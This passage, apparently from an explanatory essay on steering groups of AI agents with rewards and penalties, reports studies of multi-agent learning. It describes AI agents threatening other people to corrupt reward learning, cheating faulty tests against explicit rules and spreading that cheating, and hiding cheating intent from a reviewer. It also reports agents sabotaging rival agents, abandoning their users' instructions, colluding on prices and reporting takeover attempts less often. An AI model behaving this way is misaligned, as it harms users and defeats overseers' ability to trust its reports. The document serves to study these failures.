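Suppose θ is 0.8 for one person and 0.3 for the other. The first person values 90 vaccines of type one at 72 and the mixed batch at 50. If the second person honestly asks for type two, their assistant won't help make 90 of type one. But the first person's assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the second person asks for type one. If the second person gives in, their assistant learns the wrong reward function and acts on it.

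Ward and colleagues suggest building assistants that assume people want similar things, so that an assistant can learn from the other person's honest answer. Suppose an assistant believes that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18, and the people say they prefer different types. One θ must be above 1/2 and the other below it, so both are between 4/9 and 5/9. In that range, 90 vaccines of a single type are worth less than 90 × 5/9 = 50, so the mixed batch is better for both people. An assistant that silenced the other person with a threat would not learn this.

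The assumption can easily be false, for example when the values are 0.8 and 0.3. Ward and colleagues add that an assistant has less reason to listen once it is sure of the preferences of the person it assists, and that it might interrogate the other person for more information. The game is only an illustration, so it doesn't show how often learning agents would discover such threats.

Changing the reward for vaccines can't reliably solve this problem, because an assistant that wants a different outcome still gains by changing what the other assistant learns. A designer could penalize threats, but would have to detect them first. It may be safer to collect feedback where other agents can't reach the person giving it, or to have someone check the feedback before an agent learns from it.

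### Steering toward a bad outcome

The methods for steering a group work whether or not the target is good for anyone. In Stag and Hare, suppose a hostile designer promises a bonus of 0.6 to an agent that plays Hare while the other plays Stag. An agent then earns 1.1 instead of 1 by playing Hare against Stag, and still earns 0.5 instead of nothing by playing Hare against Hare. Hare is now strictly dominant, so learners that had been hunting together switch to it. Their joint earnings fall from 2 to 1 per round, and once both play Hare, the designer pays nothing.

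A designer may also have its own reasons to allow collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* (Courthoud, 2021) studies a platform that uses its own learning program to decide which products to feature. The program maximises the platform's profit, so its effect on collusion depends on how the platform charges sellers. If the platform charges a fee on each sale, it gains from more sales and therefore from lower prices, but if it takes a share of the sellers' profits, it gains from higher prices. A regulator could improve the platform's incentives by changing the fees it may charge.

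Better reward functions don't help when the designer wants to cause harm, because the agents are already learning what the designer intends. The agents' owners need to control who can change the rewards and to inspect the whole payment rule. In Stag and Hare, an auditor who checked only the payments made after the agents had settled would find nothing, even though the promise of 0.6 was still keeping them from hunting together.

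## Do rewards and penalties steer groups of language-model agents?

A language model can receive a reward in two ways. In training, a program scores what the model does and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers can instead keep the weights fixed and describe payoffs in the model's instructions, or show it a verdict such as "accepted". The model may act on what it reads, but the payoff doesn't affect its next conversation.

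The theory of no-regret learners and Q-learners is about training. A model with fixed weights may respond to a promised payment without any trial and error, or ignore it however large it is. A tax that works on models that read about it could therefore fail as a training signal, and vice versa.

### Training models together

Language models start out fairly cooperative, but ordinary reinforcement learning can make them selfish. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models in three two-player games, with each agent learning from its own reward. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so the models wouldn't recognise it. In the others, agents divided items they valued differently, either without communicating or after exchanging messages. In all three games, average rewards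 ended at the level expected from greedy play. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model without this training, because it cooperated too readily.

Always cooperating is therefore not a good solution either. Piche and colleagues instead used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent's learning accounts for how its partner will respond. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual play. Ordinary learning reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, the partner's advantage multiplied by the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages.

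Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner. Ordinary learning discourages it. The extra term multiplies the partner's advantage by the sum of the agent's earlier advantages. If that sum is 1, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent learns to help. If the sum is −1, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, so it learns to withhold help. (The full formula also discounts older advantages and has an adjustable weight.) Agents trained this way cooperated with each other, and a greedy agent that kept learning against a fixed copy of one couldn't exploit it. But training requires the partner's advantages, which rival firms may not share.

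One agent can steer another without this information. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents based on Gemma 2, a small model (2 billion parameters). One agent updated its weights after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games and saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its play changed its partner. The table gives the average reward per round.

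| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with a higher reward to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually defected more until it exploited the partner in almost every round. In the stag hunt, 90% of pairs without a shaper ended up hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper hunted stag.

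The last row is the most useful for a designer because the researchers changed only the shaper's reward, but the partner learned to cooperate too. A designer who owns one agent may therefore be able to steer an agent that belongs to somebody else. But when the shaper received the sum of both payoffs instead, it learned to cooperate while its partner defected. Cooperating always raises the total in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so this shaper gained by cooperating even with a defector. These results come from one small model in games with two actions and may not extend to long conversations between larger models.

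The partner also has to be able to respond. In small simulations in *MAPoRL* (2025), two agents trained together collaborated much more than a single agent whose partner collaborated at a fixed rate of 50% to 70%. The single agent couldn't gain future help by helping now, so it tended to avoid collaborating.

A designer who owns the whole team can train it on one shared reward. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small organisation. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists, who share files and a message board. Every copy learns from the team's result, with no estimate of what each one contributed. Despite this credit assignment problem, the organisations' average score across 16 benchmarks and several team sizes rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps.

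After training, an organisation with eight specialists scored 39.0% on a test of hard mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the same model working alone. Across all the benchmarks, much of the gain came from extra computation. A single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain, but would take roughly three times as long.

Training also changed behaviour that the reward didn't cover. Throughout training, agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios, an attempted takeover and a cyberattack, they became less likely to report the problem to humans. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded outside reports, but they haven't tested this explanation. If they're right, this is another case where the agents learned a goal that differed from the reward they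 were given. The copies all share one set of weights, so they aren't independent learners.

Training can also assign credit more precisely. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes separate rewards for sharing information, asking for it and answering privately. A single message can contain a useful fact and a pointless repetition, so the method rewards the relevant part instead of the whole message. This requires an evaluator that can recognise useful information.

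### Payoffs that models only read about

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with fixed weights respond to sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share a pool, an agent gets back about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) for each token it contributes. But if they all contribute everything, each receives 32 tokens, compared with the 20 it would have if nobody contributed.

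Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend 1 token to give another agent 1 token or take 3 from it. An agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 20 × (1 − 1.6/7), or about 15.4 tokens, but loses 18 if the other six each spend 1 token to punish it.

The table includes figures from an earlier experiment with people, whose choice of group is for the final rounds.

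| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |

The reasoning model o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, behaved most like the selfish agents of game theory. It mostly chose the group without sanctions, and contributed at most 5 tokens in 69% of cases. Llama agents contributed almost all their tokens but hardly ever punished each other. They may have responded to the possibility of punishment or simply been inclined to cooperate, so high contributions alone don't prove that penalties are working.

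More recent models respond to payoffs more consistently. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that all six models they tested defected in social dilemmas played once, with or without reasoning. They then let the agents play repeatedly, see each other's reputations, hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign contracts that move payoffs between them.

A simple contract can make cooperation the better choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner earns nothing. If they agree that a lone defector pays its partner 1.5, defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 for cooperating. Cooperating against a defector also earns 1.5, which is more than the 1 for defecting. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant, and neither agent pays when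 both cooperate.

Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repeated play was much less effective when agents kept meeting new partners. Cooperation under these mechanisms increased when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-earning models became more common. The models' explanations mostly referred to their own gain, so here they cooperated for roughly the reasons game theory predicts. An outside designer still has to get the agents to accept a contract and make sure they pay.

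Copies of one model may also respond to an incentive in the same way at the same time. In experiments described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that could exchange messages in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma settled on the same strategy and all defected at once. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A designer who tests an incentive on one agent could easily miss these group effects.

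The largest test of taxes on language models is less informative about how the models respond. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to simulate 100 workers, each with its own occupation and opinions. The workers chose how many hours to work, and another copy of the model set the tax rates for seven income brackets. The weights stayed fixed, but the agents' instructions included a record of what they had tried and how well it had worked.

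The planner's taxes raised a measure of social welfare that gave more weight to low earners by 93% compared with US federal rates. A direct search that adjusted the planner's rates raised it by 114%. The workers needed time to adapt: the planner reached only 65% of the best possible welfare with tax years of 16 steps, but 90% with 128 steps. However, the simulation sometimes told workers that their last change had lowered their utility and that they should now work more. Some of their response to taxes therefore came from following instructions, and without them a model might adjust less.

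### When agents see each other cheat

Penalties can affect agents that merely see them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received no training or payments. The experiments mainly varied what agents could see of their teammates' work and how the record labelled it.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass particular tests and told agents to stop and report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

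In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. These agents had been told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and Vaid traced the cheating to that one sentence. With the sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The stated condition for success led many agents to break an explicit rule, even though acceptance earned them nothing.

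Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Results varied widely by model. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated without an accepted cheat in the record and 86% with one. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Agents often copied the cheat even after it was rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) also cheated. In another, the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised. The note reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. It is the closest these experiments come to testing a visible penalty, but because it also reported the reversal, the separate effect of each is unknown.

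Showing agents that another agent was penalized for cheating warns them against it, but can also teach them how to cheat. The test was faulty and every honest solution failed it, while the record contained code that passed. Even without a label or a teammate's name, a working cheat raised cheating among single agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. A designer might therefore do better to announce the penalty and hide the code. Vaid hasn't tested this, but suggests future research on removing rejected cheats from the record.

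The experiments don't show that penalties fail in training, because the rejected agents lost no reward and their weights didn't change. If training had lowered their reward for every detected cheat, they would probably have learned to cheat less often or in ways the reviewer missed. Vaid cites earlier work in which a model penalized for suspicious reasoning kept cheating but learned to hide its intention.

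The effect of seeing an accepted cheat can carry over to new problems. Among agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% against 32%). Starting a new conversation may therefore remove most of the influence, which it couldn't do if training had changed the weights.

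Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, and another 64 always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

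Copying the planted agent can't explain all of this cheating. In the first of these rounds, about 21 agents per network cheated (11% of the remaining 191), but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. A further experiment suggests that agents cheated partly because they saw honest teammates fail. After seeing six honest teammates fail the test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Cheating also depended on the problem, as none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second one.

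Warnings from honest agents were more effective, especially early on. In the networks, they held cheating to 12% instead of 30%. In small teams, the warning was a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. After reading it, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they had seen was unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted. The order in which agents receive information can therefore matter more than its content.

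### Giving an agent responsibility

A group can also go wrong because no agent considers a problem its own. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to detect at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflicted, because the test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of those patients at $4,000 each, which costs $108,000 and exceeds the $100,000 budget.

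With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. But in another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's safety score fell by only 3 points. So a designer can't predict a team's behaviour from how the model behaves alone, or even from how a team behaved on another task.

The table gives the estimated improvement in detecting sepsis over an ordinary team, across the models tested.

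| Arrangement | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 |
| Manager writes a safety specification | 15 |
| One programmer is safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |

The result for group chat could be due to chance, and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Agents in ordinary teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix the harmful results they found. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in this task, but less of the gap in the news task. The specification worked differently, apparently by making each programmer more cautious.

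Missing priorities can cause similar failures. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with no jobs of its own to teams of Claude agents sharing the computing budget described earlier, and results improved at every team size. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than a single coordinator, but teams serving sixteen did not.

In another of their settings, four agents each had to get a software change approved before a deadline, but there wasn't enough capacity to test all four changes. Teams delivered about 80% of the best possible value, compared with more than 90% for a coordinator. Telling every agent the priority order and having a lead drop the change ranked last raised the teams to 97%. With slightly different instructions, teams did about as well without a lead, so in this case a shared priority order mattered more than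 a leader.

These remedies cost less than continuing payments, but they require someone who can instruct the agents, and they don't always work. Anthropic gave groups of agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game and found that assigning roles or naming a chief executive made little difference. The agents produced poor games under every arrangement.

Instructions can even cause conflict. Anthropic also told three agents to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without mentioning the other agents. The agents sabotaged one another by disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the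 losers abandoned their own users' instructions.

### Markets designed for agents

Agents with different owners need a way to settle such conflicts that doesn't depend on their goodwill. Anthropic points out that people have courts, reputations and other institutions to settle theirs, and it calls for research on equivalents for agents. *Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, proposes designing agent markets deliberately instead of letting them emerge. Auctions would allocate scarce resources, and "mission economies" would direct agents toward collective goals. The paper also considers how closely such markets should connect to the human economy, since a close connection could let failures spread. It doesn't show that agents would behave well in such a market.

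A market might have helped in the overloaded job system, where a charge for each request would have given agents a reason to send fewer. But a market also gives agents new ways to defeat the designer's aim. When Anthropic told agents to maximise their own profits as sellers, they colluded on prices. After the experimenters removed every direct channel between them, the agents continued to match each other's prices through a public list. The designer of a market would therefore have to decide which prices the agents can see, as well as what they earn.
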